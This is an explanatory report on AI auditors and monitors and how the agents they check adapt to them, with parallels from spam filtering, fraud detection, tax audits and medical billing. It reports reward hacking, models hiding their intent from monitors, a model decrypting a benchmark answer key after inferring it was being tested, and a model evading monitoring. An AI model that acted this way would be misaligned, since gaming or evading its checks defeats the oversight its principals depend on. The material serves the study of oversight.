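# AI Auditors and the AI Agents They Check: How Each Adapts to the Other

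## The principal, the agent and the auditor

An AI auditor is an AI system that checks another AI system's work for error, fraud or misconduct. The system that does the work is the agent, and the person or organisation that wants it done is the principal. Software companies use auditors to review code that agents have written and to stop dangerous commands before an agent runs them. AI developers also use auditors during training to score a model's answers. An auditor that scores whether an answer is correct is called a verifier, and one that reads the agent's reasoning or actions is called a monitor.

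The words principal and agent come from economics. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, describe a principal-agent problem as one in which an agent acts for a principal, their interests conflict, and one of them knows things the other does not. They tested language models as shopping assistants with two principals. In one test the customer wanted an electric car, but the assistant's instructions also included a statement of deep commitment to the oil company Shell. The assistant sometimes bought a petrol Porsche even though a cheaper Tesla was available.

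Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that writes expense claims from receipts and calendar entries, and uses a second AI system to read each claim and either pay or flag it. The company is the principal of both systems and wants to refund only real costs. The claim writer is the agent and the claim checker is the auditor. If the company judges the claim writer by the share of its claims that get paid, the claim writer can do well by writing accurate claims or by writing inaccurate ones that the checker fails to flag.

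### Why AI systems replace people as auditors

People used to do this checking, but they do less of it now, partly because of the volume. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025. Human checking also slows the work, because a coding agent that must ask permission before each risky command stands idle until somebody answers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that gives or refuses that permission in the user's place.

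Skill also matters, and in one experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than an automated check did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment, which involved 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Much of this seems to be lost attention rather than missing knowledge, since ordinary users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no project of their own at risk. The result is good evidence that approving prompts out of habit is unreliable,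 but it doesn't show much about how a careful expert would perform.

### Three error rates

Three rates describe how a check is going. The violation rate is the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong or forbidden, detected or not. The catch rate is the share of those violations that the auditor detects. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the auditor wrongly flags.

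Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured error rates for an earlier version of its check. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the false-positive rate was 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the check missed 17%, so its catch rate was 83%. With 52 cases, a single one shifts the catch rate by about two percentage points. The check has two stages. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these cases but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses from the full check in return for far fewer false alarms.

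That trade is less reckless than it sounds, because people switch off an auditor that keeps interrupting them. Trębacz and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's code reviewer, express the value of raising a possible bug as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

where P(correct) is the probability that the bug is real. A reviewer that follows this rule stays silent about some bugs it suspects, which lowers its catch rate on purpose.

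### How an agent adapts

An agent can adapt to its auditor through training on the auditor's verdicts, through selection, and through reasoning about the check while it works.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a reward model (a model trained on human judgements), from another AI system acting as judge, or from a program such as a set of software tests. When the score is the auditor's verdict, a padded expense claim that passes gets the same score as an honest one, so training makes both kinds of claim more likely. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised models for reasoning that a monitor had flagged, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

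Selection needs no training. The claim writer could draft fifty versions of a claim, run each past a copy of the checker and submit the one with the best score. Each draft may be unobjectionable on its own, but the procedure favours whatever the checker overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, cites a proof that for a broad class of such methods, true quality first rises and then falls as the search widens. A company that tries five claim writers and keeps the one with the most approvals is also selecting, though it may not realise it.

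An agent can also work out during a task that someone is checking it, and act on that conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,266 problems from *BrowseComp*, a test of difficult web searches. In two cases, after failing to find the answer honestly, the model inferred that it was taking a test, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key. It tried the same thing in 16 others. This behaviour is rare, but it matters because an agent can adapt this way in minutes, and the adaptation works against an auditor that the agent never encountered in training.

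All three routes run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to quality once somebody aims at the measure itself. Wang and colleagues put it in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the true worth of output y on task x, and r̃(x, y) the score that the evaluator gives it. The gap between them is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

For a padded claim that passes, r̃ is high, r\* is low and Δ is negative. Gaming means moving towards such outputs. At first, high scores go with good work because the agent's outputs resemble the examples developers used to build the evaluator. Stronger pressure pushes the agent towards unusual outputs, which were rare among those examples, and the score is least reliable for them. Researchers have measured how far training can go before true quality starts to drop.

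### How an auditor adapts

The auditor's owner can also fix problems by retraining the auditor on violations it missed, writing new rules, or changing the audit rate (the share of outputs that get a full check). Random audits fall under the last of these, and game theorists study them as the inspection game.

Anthropic's check missed fewer attacks after the company repaired it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then ran the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Overall,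 the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This is a real gain, and it generalised beyond the examples Anthropic already had. But the comparison used the same unseen attacks before and after the repair, so it tested the improved auditor only against attacks that had not adapted to it.

Wang and colleagues use the term evaluator-policy co-adaptation for what happens when the evaluator changes as well as the agent ("policy" is the technical word for the model in training). Developers retrain reward models, strengthen judges and add adversarial examples, then retrain the agent against the revised evaluator. Each repair changes the conditions the agent learns under, and the agent's old tendency may reappear in a form that is harder to see.

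The survey treats this process as a cause of gaming and also as a remedy for it, since an evaluator that never changes soon falls behind. The two positions are compatible because the effect depends on where the evaluator's corrections come from. If the agent and evaluator learn only from each other, they can settle on shared shortcuts. The survey therefore calls for either human preference data from outside the loop or an evaluator trained specifically against the agent's exploits. The preference data is an outside check, a source of truth that neither the agent nor the evaluator can influence. Training against exploits still leaves open who decides what counts as an exploit.

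### What a falling number of alarms means

Companies tend to watch the number of alarms, because the auditor's log supplies it for free. With violation rate v, catch rate c and false-positive rate f, the share of outputs that raise an alarm is

vc + (1 − v)f

In this invented example, a checker reviews 10,000 expense claims, 5% of which are violations. It has a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it raises 400 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and misses 100 bad claims. The table shows the results if the violation rate drops to 2%, if the catch rate drops to 32%, or if both do.

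| | Catch rate stays at 80% | Catch rate falls to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation rate stays at 5%** | 495 alarms, 100 bad claims missed (no change) | 255 alarms, 340 bad claims missed (better concealment) |
| **Violation rate falls to 2%** | 258 alarms, 40 bad claims missed (better conduct) | 162 alarms, 136 bad claims missed (both at once) |

Better conduct and better concealment produce almost the same number of alarms, 258 and 255, but the number of bad claims the company pays differs by a factor of more than eight. The bottom right cell has the fewest alarms, and the agent's conduct has improved, yet the company pays more bad claims than it did at the start.

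Current AI systems raise the same difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes experiments on models trained not to act covertly against their instructions. Reasoning about being tested itself made the models act covertly less often, so part of the measured improvement may come from the models recognising a test. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performs better than earlier models and is also better at avoiding monitoring.

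OpenAI's code reviewer and code-writing agent are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues concede that they have no clean direct measure of whether the model games its own checks. So they compare how often a comment leads the author to change the code, which is 46% of the time for code written entirely by the agent and 53% for code written by people. They take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on the agent's code. The comparison helps show whether the comments are useful, but it leaves out bugs the reviewer didn't comment on, which is where concealment would show.

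### Four outcomes

After an agent and its auditor have adapted to each other, the result may be compliance, evasion, collusion or overload. Under compliance, the violation rate falls because violations no longer benefit the agent. The other three leave violations undetected, for different reasons.

Evasion means that the agent's outputs have changed so that the auditor no longer recognises the violations in them. Faked receipts are a current example, though here people are cheating with the help of AI tools. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) cites data from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. AI-made receipts rose from none of the fakes AppZen flagged in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. They averaged about $100, compared with $182 for the older kind made from templates, so they fell below many companies' limits for automatic payment.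 These are a vendor's figures and cover only the fakes it caught. CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes AppZen's technology chief as saying that fakes remain an extremely small share of all receipts. PYMNTS recommends an outside check, such as a card record, which shows whether the purchase took place however realistic the receipt looks.

In collusion, the auditor passes violations it could have caught. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied human auditors of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers then changed the incentives to reward accurate reporting. With less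 reason to please the plants, auditors reported more truthfully. The plants cut their pollution, and the industry moved from collusion towards compliance.

A theoretical paper, *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), suggests paying evaluators enough that no bribe from those they evaluate could outweigh their pay. This remedy suits people, but an AI auditor can let an AI agent's errors pass without any bribe or agreement, simply because the two share blind spots. Shared blind spots are likely when a model reviews its own output.

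An overloaded auditor is still honest and competent but doesn't have enough time or computing power for each item. The testers who stopped noticing dangerous commands after 50 prompts were overloaded. AI auditors have a similar problem. When Trębacz and colleagues cut the amount of computation their reviewer could use, it found fewer known bugs, and the drop was steeper for AI-written code than for human-written code.

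### The question for the cases

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the OpenAI article, describes the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets a more demanding standard. It defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviour, and scalable oversight as the question of whether the methods can be robust enough to train systems beyond human ability. Using AI auditors is one approach to the problem, but it works only as far as somebody has reason to trust the auditor.

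That trust has some basis for now. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the same report, finds that existing methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode, including models' limited ability to game tests. An auditor's past score is therefore weak evidence of its future score. A principal needs to know whether the auditor is still accurate after the agent has adapted to it. To find out, someone has to let the agent adapt and then compare the auditor's verdicts on the new outputs with an outside check.

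## Fraud and spam detection: detectors and offenders that adapt to each other

Spam filters and fraud detectors have the longest record of any automated check against opponents who adapt. Those opponents are mostly people: spammers, loan applicants, tax evaders and companies that file reports with a regulator. Like the agent, they produce something that a detector screens, and they gain if it passes. Unlike the expense-claim writer, they don't act for the principal. Their choices are simpler than a language model's, so researchers have been able to define the contest exactly and solve parts of it.

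Early spam filters worked well until spammers began padding their messages with ordinary words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers moved on to new ones. Statisticians already had methods for handling data that change over time, a problem they call drift. Those methods treat drift as having an outside cause, such as a change of season, but in spam filtering the detector itself causes much of it.

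### A spam filter that allows for the spammer's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who both have costs. They began with naive Bayes, at that time the standard method. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight:

weight = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail) ]

Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in ordinary mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

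Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, which may represent effort or lost sales, since a message that no longer advertises anything is useless to its sender. The spammer therefore looks for the set of changes that brings the message's total weight under the threshold with the smallest combined penalty. In the experiments, getting a spam message through was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The spammer does best by adding the most innocent-looking words first. If even the best set of changes has a penalty greater than the value of getting through, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

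Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter with this spammer in mind. For each incoming message x′, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The rest of the calculation is unchanged. A message full of innocent words no longer counts as innocent if a spammer would have produced exactly that message.

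The main test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. When the spam was not disguised, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 messages and caught about 80%. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed after the spammer disguised them.

| The spammer's method | Plain filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
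| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words cut the plain filter's catch rate from 80% to zero, and the adversary-aware filter restored it to 80%. Synonyms were harder to counter. The adversary-aware filter also wrongly flagged fewer legitimate messages than the plain filter, which flagged two. It flagged none when the spammer added words or characters, and one when the spammer used synonyms.

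Part of the reason is that once spammers disguise their work, a message that looks like obvious spam is less likely to be spam. The adversary-aware filter can therefore release some legitimate mail that looks suspicious. Taken literally, though, the equations assign zero probability to a spammer sending an undisguised message when an easy disguise was available, so a careless spammer who sent one anyway would get through. An owner would therefore want to keep some of the old filter running alongside the new one.

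The 93 also depends on what each side knows. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows the plain filter's exact weights. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and instead study an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the filter. If they are right, the spammer in the test is too strong in this respect. But it is too weak in another, because it prepares its messages against the plain filter and doesn't know that the owner has replaced that filter. Researchers in adversarial machine learning have repeatedly found that defences tested only on fixed attacks look stronger than they are.

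In a further experiment, Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns. In each round the spammer trained a naive Bayes model to copy the current filter's verdicts and used that model to disguise its messages, and the filter then adjusted to the new disguises. The adversary-aware filter did better than the plain one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. When spammers use a set of innocent words heavily, the next filter learns to associate those words with spam, so the spammers drop them. The words then look innocent again in the data, and two rounds later the spammers return to them. The labels in this loop came from the filter's own verdicts, so no outside check interrupted it.

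### Moving the cutoff

An owner who expects people to respond to a rule can take that response into account when choosing it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books they had no intention of reading. In the paper's model, the owner publishes a rule, and each applicant then decides whether to alter their features to satisfy it. Altering them takes money or effort and doesn't make the applicant any better qualified. The owner wants the rule's verdict on the altered features to match the applicant's true status.

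Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is above 60, and sets its cutoff at 60. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and each point of artificial improvement costs 1. An applicant with true score s will pay to reach the cutoff if

60 − s < 10

so everyone above 50 gets a loan. (An applicant at exactly 50 would gain nothing from the effort and stays put.) If the bank raises the cutoff to 70, only people above 60 find it worthwhile to reach it, and the bank ends up lending to exactly the people it wanted.

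Raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 solves the bank's problem but shifts the expense to qualified applicants. Imagine one applicant at each whole-number score. With the cutoff at 60, the ten unqualified applicants from 51 to 60 get loans and spend a total of 45 on improving their scores. With the cutoff at 70, they get no loans and spend nothing, but the ten qualified applicants from 61 to 70 have to spend 45 to get theirs. The person at 61 spends 9 to get a loan worth 10. An honest hospital is in a similar position when it has to document every treatment more fully because others pad their bills, with or without AI-assisted billing software. The principal in this model counts only correct verdicts, so its score leaves out what qualified applicants spend.

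The result depends on the bank knowing what gaming costs. Suppose some applicants can buy a point for half the usual price. They can climb 20 points, so a cutoff of 70 admits any of them who start above 50 and no longer separates applicants above 60 from those below. Raising the cutoff to 80 would keep out those who start between 50 and 60, but it would also exclude applicants between 60 and 70 who pay the full price, so no single cutoff works for both groups.

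Hardt and colleagues prove their positive result for what they call separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here x is where the applicant starts and y is where they end up. The cost depends only on a value attached to each position, as with books, where moving from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. With a known cost of this form, their algorithm can use labelled examples to learn a rule as close to the best possible as the principal likes. It tries out shifted cutoffs, much as the bank did. For general costs, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be beyond any efficient algorithm.

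Knowing exactly how hard each feature is to change may matter less in practice than these theorems suggest. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They made rough estimates by hand of how hard each feature would be for a spammer to change. Adding words is easy, but removing a link or a phone number defeats the purpose of the message. They then deliberately made these estimates wrong in the test, and the method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. The gaming was simulated, so real spammers had no chance to find tactics the researchers hadn't thought of. Still, it seems sound to advise that a detector rely on features that are hard to fake, such as card records when checking expense claims.

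Keeping the rule secret is an alternative, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that the rule would stay secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted.

### When retraining settles

Most owners retrain the detector on recent data when they notice it has become worse, which is simpler than solving a game. The new detector changes people's behaviour again, so the owners retrain again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this repeated retraining settles on a stable detector. A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. Gaming a detector is a special case of this. Another example is a bank that charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

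Write D(θ) for the data that appear once the owner has deployed a model with settings θ, and ℓ for the error the owner wants to keep small. Each round of retraining then chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θₜ)

Retraining selects the model that performs best on the data produced under the old model. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

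Three quantities decide whether retraining gets there. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The other two describe the error function: γ is a minimum for how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly its slope changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If

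ε < γ/β

this factor is below one, and retraining converges to a single stable model. With a factor of one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. In plain terms, retraining settles if people react mildly enough to changes in the model.

If people react strongly to a model's predictions, repeated retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 1 and 0, without end. The innocent words in the spam experiment cycled in much the same way.

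A stable detector can also be a poor one. This can happen to the bank in the earlier example if, after each round, it learns who was truly qualified and resets the cutoff to whatever would have made the fewest mistakes on the scores it saw. At a cutoff of 60, the ten unqualified borrowers all show a score of exactly 60, so a cutoff of 61 looks perfect. Once the bank adopts it, nine unqualified applicants and one qualified applicant show 61. Moving to 62 appears to replace nine mistakes with one, so the bank raises the cutoff again. This continues until the cutoff reaches 65, where five unqualified and five qualified applicants show the same score. On those scores, raising the cutoff would wrongly reject five people to keep out five others, so the bank stops there and makes five bad loans in every round.

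A cutoff of 70 would have produced none. The bank misses it because it treats the scores in its data as fixed, when qualified applicants would have paid to raise their scores to 70 and unqualified ones would have given up. Each time the bank retrains, it corrects for how people responded to the last cutoff without anticipating how they will respond to the new one.

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model must be close to the best one when reactions are mild. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the error depends on the data. This bound is useful for a credit score that applicants can barely influence, but much less so for professional fraud, where ε is likely to be large.

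*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that algorithms that keep regret low also reach a form of stability. Regret is the amount by which a learner's total errors exceed those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The result covers many more problems than the 2020 theorem did.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, goes further and allows the model's influence to be as strong as one likes. The condition is that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the simplest version, the average outcome is αf\* + βh, where f\* is this stable signal, h is the model now in use, and β (a different quantity from the β above) is the strength of the feedback. If the owner adds a penalty δ for large predictions, each round gives

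fₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

and this converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ. With β = 3, ordinary retraining would run away. A penalty of δ = 6 makes the distance to the resting point shrink to three sevenths of its size each round, and the model ends up proportional to the stable signal. It gets the scale wrong but puts cases in the right order.

The success of retraining a fraud detector depends on whether its input features contain a stable signal. Hardt's example of a stable signal is a video's quality, which affects how long people watch it regardless of what the platform recommends. Similarly, an offender can change how a receipt looks but not whether the purchase took place. If offenders can copy every feature that honest people have, there is no stable relation between features and fraud for retraining to find.

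### Labels that arrive late

These results also assume that the owner learns the truth about each case before retraining, but fraud teams often have to wait for it. A card issuer may find out that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it, which can take weeks. Until then, the payment looks like an ordinary purchase in the records. The issuer may never find out whether a payment it blocked was genuine.

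Suppose a new trick produces 100 fraudulent payments in a month, and cardholders have disputed 20 of them by the time the issuer retrains its detector. The training data will contain 20 examples of the trick labeled "fraud" and 80 labeled "genuine". Retraining on these data may make the detector worse at catching the trick. If the issuer waits three months, most of the labels will be right, but the offenders may have switched to a different trick.

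Document fraud shows how quickly offenders can change their methods. Among the fakes that AppZen flags, AI-made receipts went from absent to dominant in little more than a year, so a detector trained on flagged fakes from early 2025 would have had no examples of them. The difficulty with labels applies here too, because some of the rise may come from better recognition of AI-made receipts rather than a change in what people submit.

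A partial remedy is to investigate a small random sample of cases, including ones that the detector passed. The detector's verdicts don't affect which cases are sampled, so the sample can reveal a new trick that the detector misses entirely. This approach is expensive if fraud is rare, since most of the investigations will find nothing, and it works only if the investigators can recognise the fraud when they see it.

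### Tax schemes and audit rules that evolve together

The effect of a blind spot is easiest to see when both sides adapt repeatedly, as tax authorities and promoters of tax shelters have done. The American authorities disallowed a shelter called BOSS (Bond and Options Sales Strategies) and changed their audits to detect it. Promoters then replaced it with a variant called Son of BOSS, which those audits didn't catch. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation built to anticipate such replacements.

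The simulation contains two populations, one of tax schemes and one of audit rules. A scheme is a sequence of transactions between taxpayers and the partnerships they own. An audit rule is a list of suspicious events with a weight for each. The weights add up to one, since auditors can't give everything priority. The program runs each scheme through a simplified version of American partnership tax law and calculates the loss it lets the taxpayer deduct. It then scores the scheme as

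deductible loss × (1 − audit score)

where the audit score stands for the likelihood of an audit. The audit rule receives the same number with a minus sign. In each generation the program keeps the better schemes and the better rules, recombines them and makes small random changes. This method is called a genetic algorithm.

Hemberg and colleagues used a real tax scheme called iBOB as their test case. In their example, Mr Jones indirectly owns most of a hotel. His share is worth $198 but cost him only $119 for tax purposes, so selling it would give him a taxable gain of $79. Before selling, he has a family trust that he controls buy the partnership share that holds the hotel. The trust pays with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour. Tax rules then let the trust treat $198 as the cost of its share, so there is no taxable gain when the hotel is sold for its market price. Each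 step looks legal if an auditor considers it alone.

In the first experiment, no item on the audit list could detect iBOB. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for 100 generations each. Early on, the schemes usually relied on cruder tricks that the audit list could detect, and the weights on its items shifted to catch them. iBOB took over only after this had made the crude schemes unprofitable. It appeared in 34% of the runs. In other runs, the schemes and audit rules kept changing in response to each other in cycles, or the auditors stayed ahead for a long time. Hemberg and colleagues argue that all of these runs would eventually end with iBOB, since it is the only scheme the auditors cannot counter.

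The second experiment added an item that did detect iBOB. The auditors could then detect every profitable scheme, and the schemes did as badly as possible throughout the run that the paper plots in detail.

The simulation can both cycle and settle. The cycles mostly occur before it settles, and where it settles depends on what the auditors can observe. The first experiment shows that stability isn't necessarily a good sign. Once iBOB had taken over, the audit weights stopped changing because nothing the auditors could see gave them a reason to adjust the weights. The auditors had also helped iBOB take over by making the visible schemes unprofitable.

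The evidence is limited because the simulation used no taxpayer data and the researchers decided in advance which schemes were possible and which events the auditors could see. The 34% figure would change with the number of generations. But the mechanism requires only a profitable violation that the auditor can't observe and an offender who keeps searching for one.

### What a principal can announce about its audits

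Besides changing the detector, a principal can influence offenders by deciding how often to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how a principal should do this when it can't check everyone. The paper's example is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people who, among other requirements, have less than $2,000 in countable assets. Verifying every claim would be too expensive, so the agency commits in advance to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, and claimants decide whether to lie.

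If a false claim k pays pay(k), the agency audits such claims with probability p, and the penalty is pen(k), then lying is worth

pay(k) − p × pen(k)

In an invented example, a claimant is entitled to $400 but could get $1,000 with a false claim, and the penalty is $2,000. Lying is worth more than $400 on average as long as the audit rate p is below 30%. At an audit rate of 20%, it is worth $600, so everyone entitled to less than $600 lies and everyone entitled to more tells the truth. Das and colleagues show that, in general, everyone below some threshold chooses whichever lie pays best and everyone above it is honest.

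At exactly 30% the claimant is indifferent. Das and colleagues pessimistically assume that indifferent claimants will do whatever is worst for the agency, so it has to audit slightly more than 30%. In some cases no optimal rate exists, because any rate that works could be a little lower and still work. Their algorithm quickly gets as close to the optimum as the agency wants.

Under the paper's assumptions, an agency gains nothing by looking at the week's claims before deciding where to audit. The main assumption is that no single claimant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. This seems reasonable for millions of separate households, but less so if one AI system prepared a large share of the claims, since a change in that system could shift the whole pattern.

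The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, which is a strong assumption for an AI auditor. If an audit catches a lie with probability c, the expected penalty falls to p × c × pen(k), and the audit rate needed in the example becomes 30% divided by c. If c is 60%, the agency has to audit half of the claims. If c is below 30%, even auditing every claim won't deter this claimant. Random audits are therefore less of a deterrent to agents that can conceal what they did. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, discussed later, raises the same problem.

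Das and colleagues let claimants know the audit probabilities, but not which claims the agency will audit. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that this difference matters, using a simulation of regulated companies. Each company reports a rate describing its own conduct twice a year for six years, and the regulator audits some of the 12 reports by comparing the reported rate with the true one. The setting resembles the European Union's rules for large online platforms, though the data are synthetic.

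If the company knows the audit dates, it can report honestly on those dates and overstate its performance by five percentage points on all others. None of the five audit policies in the study caught a company that did this. Choosing the dates at random made no difference if the regulator published them. For private dates, Burnat and Davidson tested two other strategies for the company, one that always overstated and one that guessed the dates. The audits caught both in all 30 runs, usually within the first few reports.

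Frequent audits don't help if each report is based on too few records. The simulated regulator flags a gap only if it is too large to be sampling error, which means above about 3.1 percentage points for a report based on 1,000 records and about 9.8 for one based on 100. A company can therefore overstate by five points in every report and pass every audit by using fewer records. A minimum sample size catches this at the first audit, but it would also flag a company that really does have few records.

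Another policy audits at regular intervals until it finds a suspicious gap, then audits every later report. Compared with regular audits alone, this halved the amount of misreporting left in unaudited reports when the company always overstated. It made no difference when the company knew the regular audit dates, because those audits never found a gap and so never triggered the extra ones.

Burnat and Davidson state that neither side learns during the simulation, so their results show how a given audit policy performs against a given trick. A real company that lost access to the dates would look for something better than guessing. It might try to infer them from the regulator's past behaviour, or make the audits less informative, as the company with 100 records did.

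## Hospital billing software and insurers' claims-review software

American hospitals and doctors usually earn more when they record a patient's illness as more serious, and insurers save money by paying for it as if it were less serious. Hospitals now use AI to draft medical notes and suggest billing codes, and insurers use it to decide which claims to pay, reduce or question. Each side gains when its software makes errors in its favour, unlike the owner of a spam filter, who simply wants correct verdicts.

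Surveys find that AI, loosely defined, is common among both insurers and hospitals. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that 84% of them used AI or machine learning. The tasks included disease-management programmes as well as claims work, so the figure doesn't measure how many insurers let software refuse or reduce a payment. For hospitals, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a late-2024 survey of 43 non-profit organisations. Of these, 60% were testing or using software that listens to visits and writes notes, and 45% were testing or using software that assigns billing codes on its own.

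### One claim, step by step

Suppose a woman with diabetes sees her regular doctor about dizziness. An AI scribe listens to the conversation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The clinic is the principal because it chose the scribe and pays for it. But the patient also depends on the note, since other doctors will read it.

Coding software then turns the note into a billing code, again on the clinic's behalf. Visits by established patients have five levels, and higher levels pay more. Since 2021 the level has depended on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. The scribe's note records that the doctor also looked at blood-sugar results and changed a dose, so the software suggests level 4. The doctor might have billed level 3 if working from a shorter note.

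The insurer's software compares the claim with its payment rules and with the bills of similar doctors. The insurer can then pay for level 4, refuse payment, or pay for level 3, which is called downcoding. The insurer is the software's principal, but it is often an agent too. Most workers with employer coverage belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and in those plans the insurer spends the employer's money.

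If the clinic objects, it can have AI draft an appeal from the note, the insurer's policy and clinical guidelines. Patients can use similar tools for their own appeals. The insurer normally decides the first appeal itself. Patients with private insurance can then take a denial to a reviewer independent of the insurer. This reviewer is the closest thing to an outside check, but still relies on a medical record that the clinic's software helped write.

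Expensive treatments often go through a similar exchange, called prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to cover the treatment before the patient receives it.

### Cheaper for each side, but not overall

In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop for leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. PHTI published the conclusions in April as *Administrative AI* (2026). According to the report, AI may make each prior authorisation cheaper for the organisation handling it, but it has not lowered the cost of the system as a whole. The report also concludes that AI is raising the levels that providers bill and inflating medical spending.

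These findings come from a workshop of industry leaders, not a controlled study. The participants spoke on condition of anonymity, which may have made them more candid but also makes their accounts harder to check. Many also had a financial interest in the findings.

AI could plausibly lower the cost of each round of a prior authorisation request without lowering the total, because the two sides may go through more rounds. PHTI cites estimates that each round costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. If AI cut that to $35, two rounds would cost as much as one did before, and three would cost $105. Several participants had seen what they called "bot wars", in which the two sides' automated systems send more and more messages about a single request. Insurers and vendors report faster processing, but PHTI found no evidence yet that the average cost per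 claim falls once the price of the software is included.

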